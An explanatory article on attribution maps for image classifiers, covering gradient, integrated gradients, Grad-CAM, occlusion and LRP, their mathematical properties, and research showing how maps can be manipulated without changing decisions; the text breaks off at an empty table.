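# Attribution maps, a network's decisions, and how decision information changes across layers

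## Classifiers, layers and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations. These operations use millions of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using labelled images. No programmer writes the rule that separates one category from another, and reading the weights does not reveal it.

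An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is an attempt to recover part of that rule for a single image. It is an array that gives each pixel a number for its importance to one output of the network, usually shown as a coloured overlay on the image. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common colour scheme, in which red marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that suppress it.

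Developers use these maps to find out whether a classifier relies on the wrong evidence. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and it reached only 82 per cent accuracy on test images. Their maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the team added pictures of male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, its accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90 per cent. The maps gave the team reason to suspect that the network relied on gender, and the count of the training pictures and the retraining supported that suspicion. A map is much harder to judge without such follow-up.

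### From pixels to a decision

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a convolutional network of eight layers that is small enough to follow step by step. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 96 small filters over the crop, each seven pixels square, in steps of two pixels. At every stop a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces each negative sum with zero:

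ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Pooling keeps only the largest value in each three-by-three neighbourhood, and a further step normalises the contrast. The output is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one pattern occurs. Four more layers apply similar operations to the feature maps beneath them and end in 256 maps of 6 by 6. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes every number from the layer below as input, and the last layer produces one raw score for each of 1,000 classes.

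That raw score is the logit of the class. The softmax function turns the logits S₁, S₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The decision is the class with the highest logit, which is also the class with the highest probability because softmax preserves order. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the decision, so the relevant quantity is the margin, which is the chosen class's logit minus a rival's.

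Most map methods work on one logit at a time. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score rather than the probability in their visualisations because a class's probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall. However, a patch of fur that raises the logits of two dog breeds equally can rank high on a map for either breed, even though it doesn't affect which of the two scores higher.

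The layer state is the set of all activations of one layer for one image. Each state depends on the image only through the state before it, so any evidence used in the decision has to pass through every layer.

The form of a layer state depends on the architecture. The main alternative to the convolutional network is the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by applying a language-model design to images with as few changes as possible. The network first cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. At that patch size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens. The network adds information about position and places a class token at the front, which starts out the same for every image. In each layer, self-attention mixes information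 between the 197 tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. The "Base" version has 12 such layers, and each token has 768 numbers in every layer. The classifier at the end uses only the final state of the class token.

A convolutional filter covers a small neighbourhood, so a position in a feature map still corresponds to a region of the image. Self-attention links all the patches from the first layer on, so a token that began as the top-left patch may, some layers later, hold information from anywhere in the image. Information in a patch token affects the decision only if attention carries it to the class token.

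### Five ways to compute a map

Let S(x) be the logit of the class under study for an image x, and let xᵢ be one pixel value. The oldest of the five methods takes the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each pixel:

gradient map: |∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ|

The magnitude of the score's gradient with respect to pixel i measures how strongly the score responds to a very small change in that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues justified this measure by analogy with a linear model, in which the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. Close to a given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. For colour images, they took the largest of the three channel values. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

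Multiplying the slope by the pixel value gives a second map, this time with a sign:

gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

This estimates how much the score would fall if pixel i were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant as the pixel changes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation. The constant-slope assumption is strong for a network with many ReLUs, whose slopes change abruptly.

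Integrated gradients drop that assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the observation that people who blame a cause are implicitly comparing the outcome with a case in which the cause is absent. Their method therefore requires a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For object recognition they propose a black image. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the image and averages the gradient along the way:

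integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The result is pixel i's share of the change in score between the baseline and the image. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The result depends on the choice of baseline. For example, a black pixel receives exactly zero when the baseline is black, however much the classifier relies on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the alternatives that researchers have tried for this reason, including the average image, a blurred copy and an average over many training images.

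Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels and works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, normally the last one, though the layer is open to choice and the map depends on it. Let Aₘ(u, v) be the value of feature map m at position (u, v), and let Z be the number of positions. Selvaraju and colleagues first compute one weight per feature map and then add up the weighted maps:

wₘ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S / ∂Aₘ(u, v), summed over all positions

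Grad-CAM: ReLU( Σₘ wₘ · Aₘ(u, v) )

A Grad-CAM map has high values where the layer is active in feature maps that, on average, raise the class score. The final ReLU removes negative values, which count against the class. For the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14, which software enlarges to the size of the image. This enlargement produces the soft blobs typical of Grad-CAM.

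The last method needs no gradients. Occlusion covers part of the image, runs the network again and records the difference:

occlusion: S(x) − S(x with region R covered)

Occlusion measures how much the score falls when region R is hidden. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. Occlusion is the only one of the five methods that measures an actual change in the output. It is slow because every position requires a new run, and the map depends on the size of the square. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject.

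Other methods, among them layer-wise relevance propagation, replace the gradient with rules of their own for passing a score back through the layers.

### Completeness

Integrated gradients have a property that the other four methods lack in general. If aᵢ is the attribution to pixel i, then

Σᵢ aᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

The attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline to the image, a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(α) be the score at the point a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the image. The total change g(1) − g(0) equals the integral of the slope g′(α) from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, that slope is the sum over all pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the score's gradient with respect to pixel i at that point. Integrating each pixel's term gives that pixel's attribution.

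Completeness puts attributions in the same units as the logit. An attribution of 0.5 means that the pixel added 0.5 to the logit, and a negative attribution means that the pixel lowered it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) likewise treats it as a full accounting of the change in the function's value. Gradient times input satisfies completeness only when the model is linear.

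However, completeness is weaker than it may sound, because it fixes only the total of the attributions, not how that total is divided among the pixels. Any path from the baseline to the image yields a complete set of attributions, and different paths divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. They also note that completeness is clearly desirable when the score itself matters and not just the top label, as in estimating insurance premiums. But a classifier's decision is its top label, and a map can account for the whole logit of the chosen class without showing which pixels kept that class ahead of its rival.

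### An example with two inputs

A function of two inputs is enough to show how far the methods diverge:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

The output grows with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1, then saturates, meaning it stays there. A network can compute this function with a single ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to expose a weakness in both gradients and occlusion. In an image, x₁ and x₂ might represent two headlights, either of which is enough for the label "car". The input here is (1, 1), where both are present, and the baseline is (0, 0), where neither is.

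At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the point where the function goes flat. A small change in either input has no effect, so the gradient and gradient times input are both (0, 0). Integrated gradients follow the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), on which both inputs equal α and the output is min(2α, 1). The slope with respect to each input is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Each input changes by 1 along the line, so multiplying by the average slope gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5). They add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), as completeness requires. Hiding one input leaves the output at 1, since f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1, but hiding both reduces it to f(0, 0) = 0.

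| Computation at (1, 1) | Result | What the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | Would a slight change in this input move the score? |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | How much would the score fall at zero input if the present slope held? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | What is this input's share of the rise from the baseline? |
| Hiding one input | 0 for either | Does the score need this input while the other is present? |
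| Hiding both inputs | 1 for the pair | Does the score need at least one of them? |

Each of these results is correct for its own question, and the error is to read one as the answer to another. The zeros are the easiest to misread. If the function had a third input that it ignored, that input would also have a gradient of zero, and hiding it would also change nothing, so neither method could tell an irrelevant input from one of two sufficient ones. Grad-CAM has the same limitation. If x₁ and x₂ were activations in the last convolutional layer, both weights would be zero and the map would be blank.

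Removing only x₁ doesn't change the score, although its attribution of 0.5 may suggest a drop of 0.5. Suppose a rival class has a constant logit of 0.5. The margin is 0.5 when both inputs are present or only one is hidden, and it falls to −0.5 when both are hidden, so the decision changes only in that last case. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), the score is already 1, so there is no increase to distribute and integrated gradients return (0, 0).

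No pair of attributions can match every removal, because each would have to be 0 and the two would also have to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for a group of methods that includes gradient times input, integrated gradients and one-feature-at-a-time occlusion, the attributions match removals of every size only if the model behaves linearly. These maps give each pixel a single number, so they cannot record how pixels work together.

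Saturation can also distort a gradient map when the function is not perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1. The output there is about 0.993 higher than at a baseline of 0, but the slope is only about 0.034, so a gradient map would show the feature as nearly irrelevant.

Even in a linear model, the plain gradient and the baseline methods can rank inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts capital in ten years' time from two investments as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment (10 against 1.05), so the next dollar should go there. Gradient times input is larger for the first (105,000 dollars against 10,000), which correctly shows that most of the forecast total comes from it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement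 between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline and the path, and otherwise reflects differences in those choices.

### Faithfulness and localisation

How good an attribution map is depends on the standard used, and two standards are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the map ranks inputs by their real effect on the model's output. Localisation is how much of the map falls on the object a person has marked, which the model may or may not use.

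This confusion dates from the first attribution maps. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the steepest gradients to lie on the object, and entered their maps in a 2013 contest for drawing boxes around objects. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had been trained on marked boxes. This was a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels. Because a map might cover only the most telling part of an object, they used a separate colour-based procedure to extend it over the rest. This step improves localisation, but it adds pixels because of their colour, not because the classifier relied on them.

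A faithful map can also fail a localisation test. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients highlight pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. If the network uses the leaf as a clue, the map is right, but a score based on pixels inside the butterfly's box would penalise it. Sarpong and Commey point out that a map can also overlap perfectly with the marked object while the model relies on something outside it.

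Selvaraju and colleagues measured localisation and faithfulness separately, and the two tests ranked c-MWP, a winner-take-all method, and CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, in opposite orders. On localisation, c-MWP had an error of 70.9 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent for CAM. For faithfulness, they compared each map with an occlusion map over 2,510 photographs, and c-MWP had a slightly higher rank correlation than CAM (0.220 against 0.208). The comparison is rough, since the two tests used different sets of images and CAM requires a modified network. Grad-CAM did better than both on both tests (56.5 per cent and 0.254), and its developers concluded that it was the more faithful method. However, 0.254 is a weak correlation, and the occlusion map used as the standard is itself a kind of attribution map, one that misses paired evidence, as described above.

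A better standard for judging attribution maps is hard to find. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* runs several methods on a photograph of ramen that a network correctly labels "soup bowl". A smoothed gradient map highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either set of regions, and a reader cannot tell which by looking at the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a faulty method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the image.

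To understand why a classifier made a decision, we need to know whether the map tracks what drives the decision, and how information about the decision changes with depth, from the pixels through the layer states to the logits. A map of the pixels cannot show how that information changes. Examining the layers can also mislead, because the most active feature in a layer may not be the one that matters most to the decision. Zeiler and Fergus found an example in a photograph of a car. The most active feature map in the fifth layer of their network responded to the lettering on the car, but when they moved the grey square over the picture, the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel.

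## When the map changes and the decision does not

If two networks return the same probabilities for every possible image, a map of what drives the decision ought to be the same for both. The common map methods do not meet this requirement. Researchers have produced very different maps from such networks, and also from pairs of images that look identical to a viewer and receive the same label.

### Adding the same function to every logit

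The amount that softmax ignores when every logit receives it does not have to be a constant. It can be any function g(x) of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out the consequence for attribution maps:

exp(Sₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + g) = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

∇(Sₖ + g) = ∇Sₖ + ∇g

The factor exp(g) cancels in the first line, so the probabilities and the decision stay the same for every image. In the second line, each logit's gradient gains the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

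Take a classifier with three inputs and two classes, whose logits are 2x₁ and 2x₂. It chooses the first class whenever x₁ is larger than x₂. Now add g = 10x₃ to both logits. The gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 10), so the map now ranks x₃ as five times as important as x₁, although no value of x₃ can change the decision. The margin is

(2x₁ + 10x₃) − (2x₂ + 10x₃) = 2x₁ − 2x₂

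and its gradient is (2, −2, 0), with or without g. The margin's gradient also includes x₂, which the first logit's gradient leaves out even though raising x₂ far enough reverses the decision.

The other methods do no better when applied to the logit. Their results are correct for the logit, but the logit alone does not determine the decision. At the input (1, 0.5, 1) with a baseline of zero, gradient times input and integrated gradients both give (2, 0, 10). These attributions add up to 12, exactly the logit's rise from the baseline, so completeness holds. Hiding x₃ lowers the logit by 10, so occlusion gives the same ranking.

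In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its final pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. In a photograph with a soccer ball, the Grad-CAM map computed from the ball's logit moved to the upper left corner. So did the map for the class "maze", which had followed the lines drawn on the grass in the original network. Grad-CAM maps computed from the probability did not change. The demonstration covers only a few photographs, but the probability maps stay the same for any image because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

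Nobody would build such a network except to mislead, but training does not rule one out. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero, and further training would leave the term in place. In an earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas argue that two ordinary training runs could produce networks that behave alike near a given image but have very different logit gradients. Neither paper measures how large the shared part is in untampered networks.

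### Explaining the margin or the probability

The remedy is to explain a quantity from which g cancels, such as the margin. The margin between classes a and b equals log(pₐ / p_b), so two networks that give the same probabilities for every input have the same margins and the same margin gradients.

With many classes, the user has to choose the rival. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three ways of doing this. Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all the other classes. With 200 classes each rival counts for only 1/199, and in their examples the result looked almost the same as the original map. Max contrast subtracts the map of the strongest rival, which amounts to explaining the margin. The maps for the top two classes are then exact opposites, and the third class plays no part. In one photograph of a bird, the head was evidence for the leading class but stronger evidence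 for the third, which max contrast missed. Their own proposal weights every rival by its share of the remaining probability:

weighted contrast for class t: ∇Sₜ − Σ αₛ ∇Sₛ, summed over s ≠ t, with αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ)

The weights αₛ add up to one, so g cancels here too. The gradient of the probability is the same expression times a constant:

∇pₜ = pₜ (1 − pₜ) · (weighted contrast)

Explaining the probability therefore ranks the pixels exactly as weighted contrast does, and takes one backward pass. In the example with three inputs, the first class has a probability of 0.731 at (1, 0.5, 1), and the gradient of that probability is about (0.39, −0.39, 0).

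The difference shows up in photographs where two classes compete. Wang and Wang show a seabird to which a network gave a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. When they blurred the pixels that counted against "albatross" on that map, the albatross probability fell below 0.05. With the weighted map, the same procedure raised it to 0.835. They repeated the test on a dataset of 200 bird species, using images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, and kept only the regions that counted in favour of that class. The class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM, and to 0.776 with the weighted version.

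Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated this experiment and obtained 0.461 and 0.759 from a starting share of 0.288. They add that the result is hardly surprising, because a map derived from the probability should be better at finding pixels that change it. This is a fair objection to using the test to compare methods, but a weaker objection to the remedy, because the probabilities, rather than a single logit, determine the decision.

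When one class dominates, the contrast makes less visible difference. For images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, Eriksson and colleagues kept only the favourable regions, and the leading class's share was 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one. When they tried the method on a vision transformer, most of the Grad-CAM maps were nonsense, with or without the contrast, probably because a token in a late layer no longer corresponds to one place in the image. A method that traces attention back through the layers gave better maps, and the contrast sharpened them when two dishes, such as pad thai and rice, had similar probabilities.

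A confident network also causes a numerical problem. At a probability of 0.999, the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) is about 0.001, so the gradient of the probability nearly vanishes. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, even though it gave misleading results in their corner experiment. The weighted contrast avoids the choice between logits and probabilities. It is the gradient of the log-odds, log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)), which keeps the cancellation and drops the small factor.

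Most methods still use logits, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which describes the choice between logits and probabilities as debated. In its example, the logit-based Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" also highlights a boxer dog in the same picture. The probability-based map subtracts the maps of the other classes, which removes the highlight on the dog.

### Shifting the input and correcting the bias

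Working with the margin does not help if the map depends on how the software encodes a pixel. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a fixed array m to every image and compensated for it inside the network. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant called the bias. If the bias becomes b − w·m, then

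w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every unit in the first layer has the same value as before, and so does everything after it. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 units each. One version received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Both versions necessarily had the same accuracy, 98.3 per cent.

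The gradient is the same in both versions because the weights are the same, but gradient times input changes. A pixel with a slope of 3 and a value of 0.2 has an attribution of 0.6 in the first encoding. In the second, its value is −0.8 and its attribution is −2.4, so evidence for the class becomes evidence against it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also change, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. They stay the same if the baseline is the darkest pixel value.

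The shift can also vary from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard, then a pattern calculated from a drawing of a cat and kept faint enough for the digit to remain visible. With the cat pattern, several methods produced an image of a cat as the explanation for a digit.

| Method | All pixels lowered by 1 | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same map | Same map |
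| Gradient times input | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, darkest value as baseline | Same map | Different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different | Different |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

PatternAttribution is a propagation method that derives its reference point from variation in the training data, so a fixed shift in the inputs does not change its maps. SmoothGrad averages another method's maps over many noisy copies of an image, and it responded to the shift as that method did.

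For integrated gradients, the repair is to state the baseline as a picture and not as a number. If the baseline is a black image, then it has to go through the same change of encoding as every other image, and

(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

The slopes along the path are also the same, so the map is identical for any shift, including the checkerboard and the cat. Using the darkest value everywhere as the baseline failed on the checkerboard because a uniform array no longer represented a black image after the shift. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data first, which undoes shifts of this kind, but they warn that it might not undo other transformations. Stating the baseline makes a map reproducible, but it does not establish that a black image is the right way to represent absence.

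### Changing the image imperceptibly

Other experiments change the image instead of the network. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a convolutional network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Even after random changes of this size, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disturb the map had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck while the label stayed the same. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb.

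Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They searched for a small change δ to the image that minimises

‖map(x + δ) − target‖² + γ ‖output(x + δ) − output(x)‖²

The first term of the loss moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the network's output nearly unchanged. In one case the target was a picture of a line of text, and the altered photograph's map reproduced it. The tests covered six map methods, with 100 images for each. Every image kept its label, and the output typically changed by about 0.001.

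The explanation for both results is curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the score changes from place to place. For a small change δ,

∇S(x + δ) ≈ ∇S(x) + Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so nobody can alter its gradient map by altering the image. A score that bends sharply is another matter. Consider S = 5x₁ + 0.001 · sin(10,000x₂). The second term never contributes more than 0.001 to the score, but its slope is 10 · cos(10,000x₂). At x₂ = 0 that slope is 10, so a gradient map ranks x₂ above x₁. At x₂ = 0.00016 the slope is almost zero, and x₂ seems irrelevant.

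This problem is worse in images with many pixels, because tiny changes to each pixel can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in a simple one-layer model, the largest relative change in the map grows with the number of inputs. Consistent with this, small CIFAR-10 images were more resistant than ImageNet photographs. Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the score the same, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. It can turn by at most the greatest curvature times the distance travelled. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at sharp kinks, where the curvature has no limit.

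Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the map on a smoother copy of the network, in which a rounded function replaces each ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

In the softplus copy of the network, a large β comes close to the original ReLU, and a small β rounds off the kink. The limit on the curvature is proportional to β, and values around 1 worked well. Smoothing the maps of the altered images restored the original maps, and the smoothed maps were harder to manipulate even when an attacker targeted them directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes, while the softplus copy needed one. The drawback is that a smoothed map describes the copy, not the original network that made the decision.

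Neither the margin nor a stated baseline solves this problem. Networks with exactly equal probabilities have the same margin gradients, but these gradients need not be similar when the probabilities are only almost equal. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a fast, shallow sine wave, like the one above, to the training loss. This hardly changes the loss but can make an arbitrarily large change to its gradient.

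Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient is correct at both images and that it is the network that is fragile. The maps are therefore not in error, but users can draw the wrong conclusion from them. A gradient that reverses after an invisible change to the image is a poor guide to what would happen if a visible part of the image changed.

### Why ordinary gradients look sensible

If g is free, the gradient of a logit could look like anything, yet in ordinary networks it tends to follow the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation that starts from a second way of reading the logits. Suppose that the network defines a joint probability density over images and classes:

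p(x, k) = exp(Sₖ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal to one. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back softmax, so this reading fits any classifier. It also implies a density of images within each class, whose logarithm has the gradient ∇Sₖ. The logit's gradient then has two parts:

∇Sₖ = ∇ log pₖ + ∇ log Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The first part depends on the probability of the class given the image. The second part is the same for every class and depends on how likely the image is under the implied density. Adding g changes only the second part. The hypothesis is that logit gradients look structured because this implied density happens to resemble the real distribution of photographs.

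To test it, Srinivas and Fleuret made the resemblance stronger or weaker and observed the effect on the gradients. They trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. One was trained as usual, one with score matching, one with "anti-score-matching", and one with only a penalty on long gradients. Score matching, a technique from generative modelling, pushes the gradient of the network's implicit log-density towards that of the real images. Roughly, it rewards the network if adding noise to a real image lowers the logit. Anti-score-matching does the opposite. To judge each implicit density, they started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise one class's logit, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the class in the result.

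| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. They looked clearest for the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty, and noisiest for the one with anti-score-matching. The first two also did better when Srinivas and Fleuret deleted the lowest-ranked pixels and measured the remaining accuracy. They advise against measuring the change in the logit, which g can alter. Surprisingly, the gradients of these two networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels the ordinary network did not need. A map can therefore do well on such a test because it reflects what the images are like, even if it comes from a different network.

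The experiments support a link between the implicit density and how the gradients look, but they don't show that this link explains the gradients of ordinary networks. The ordinary network assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its density is a poor model of photographs. The gradient penalty, which doesn't target the density, beat score matching in the recognition test. Across 20 combinations of settings that Srinivas and Fleuret tried for score matching, recognition ranged from 0.97 to 85.64 per cent, and seven combinations scored below the ordinary network. They leave open why ordinary training would make the implicit density match that of the data, but mention a possible built-in preference for short gradients as one explanation.

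A later paper, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), studies networks trained to withstand small changes to the image, whose gradients look especially clear. Real images fill only a thin region, called a manifold, of the space of all pixel arrays. The paper proves that, for very small noise, a gradient lies along the manifold exactly to the extent that changes leading off it leave the network's output unchanged. It also proves that the gradients of the best possible classifier involve only pixels that carry information about the class. On this account, a clear map can reflect the evidence and not just the typical look of the image. The proof, however, assumes that an image divides into informative pixels and a background unrelated to the class, and the researchers acknowledge that large, varied collections may not divide that way.

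If the density account is even partly right, a logit's gradient can trace a dog accurately because the network has learned what photographs of dogs look like, whichever features it uses to tell breeds apart. The dog's outline is then weak evidence about the decision. A more direct check is to disrupt the decision itself, for instance by replacing trained weights with random ones, and see whether the outline disappears.

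## When the decision changes and the map does not

Replacing the weights in the last layer of a trained classifier with random numbers ruins its decisions. A map of what drives those decisions should change too, but the maps from several popular methods stay almost the same. Many of these methods also produce nearly the same map for every class, so the map for "cat" looks like the map for "dog". Most of them are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation or work similarly, and the cause is how they pass a score back through the layers.

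### Passing a score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from one logit and divides it among the units of the layer below. The share that a unit receives is its relevance. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, and the procedure continues down to the pixels. Every step passes on as much as it receives, so the relevance in each layer adds up to the logit:

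Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = S(x)

Here i indexes the units of one layer and j those of the layer above. This property, called conservation, is a layer-by-layer form of completeness. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that it holds only approximately in practice, because the bias constants and a small term that prevents division by zero absorb some of the relevance.

The variants of LRP differ in how a unit divides its relevance. Let aᵢ be the activation of a lower unit and wᵢⱼ its weight in unit j above, so that zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ is its contribution to that unit. The z-rule divides relevance in proportion to all contributions, and the z-plus rule counts only the positive ones:

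z-rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

z-plus rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ, where z⁺ = max(0, z)

Take a network with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, hidden units h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) = 1 and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3, and the logit S = 2h₁ + h₂ = 5. The relevances of h₁ and h₂ are their contributions to the logit, 2 and 3. The inputs contribute 3 and −2 to h₁, so under the z-rule x₁ receives (3/1) × 2 = 6 from h₁ and x₂ receives (−2/1) × 2 = −4. From h₂ they receive 1 and 2. The totals are 7 and −2, which sum to the logit, 5.

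Gradient times input gives the same result, since the slopes are 7 and −1. The two methods agree in any ReLU network without biases. The z-plus rule instead sends all of h₁'s relevance to x₁, and the totals become 3 and 2. These also add up to 5, but x₂ now counts as evidence for the class, although raising it lowers the logit.

The z-plus rule still has a practical appeal. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the z-rule gives noisy, overly complex maps in deep networks, whereas rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately give visually pleasing maps that barely distinguish one class from another.

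### Why the starting class stops mattering

Each step of the procedure is a matrix multiplication. Column j of the matrix Z lists the shares that unit j sends to the units below, and the whole map is a product:

map = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

The starting vector v holds the logit of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. The matrices depend on the image and the weights, but the choice of class affects the map only through v. Under the z-plus rule, the matrices have no negative entries.

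Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a long product of non-negative matrices tends towards rank one. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of a single column c, so the matrix has the form cγᵀ, and for any starting vector

(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv) · c

The term in brackets on the right is a single number, so the class can change the strength or sign of the map but not its pattern. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when they have no non-zero position in common.

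Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, Z = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]. The relevance of "cat" starts as 1 on the first unit, and the relevance of "dog" starts as 1 on the second.

| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Difference in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
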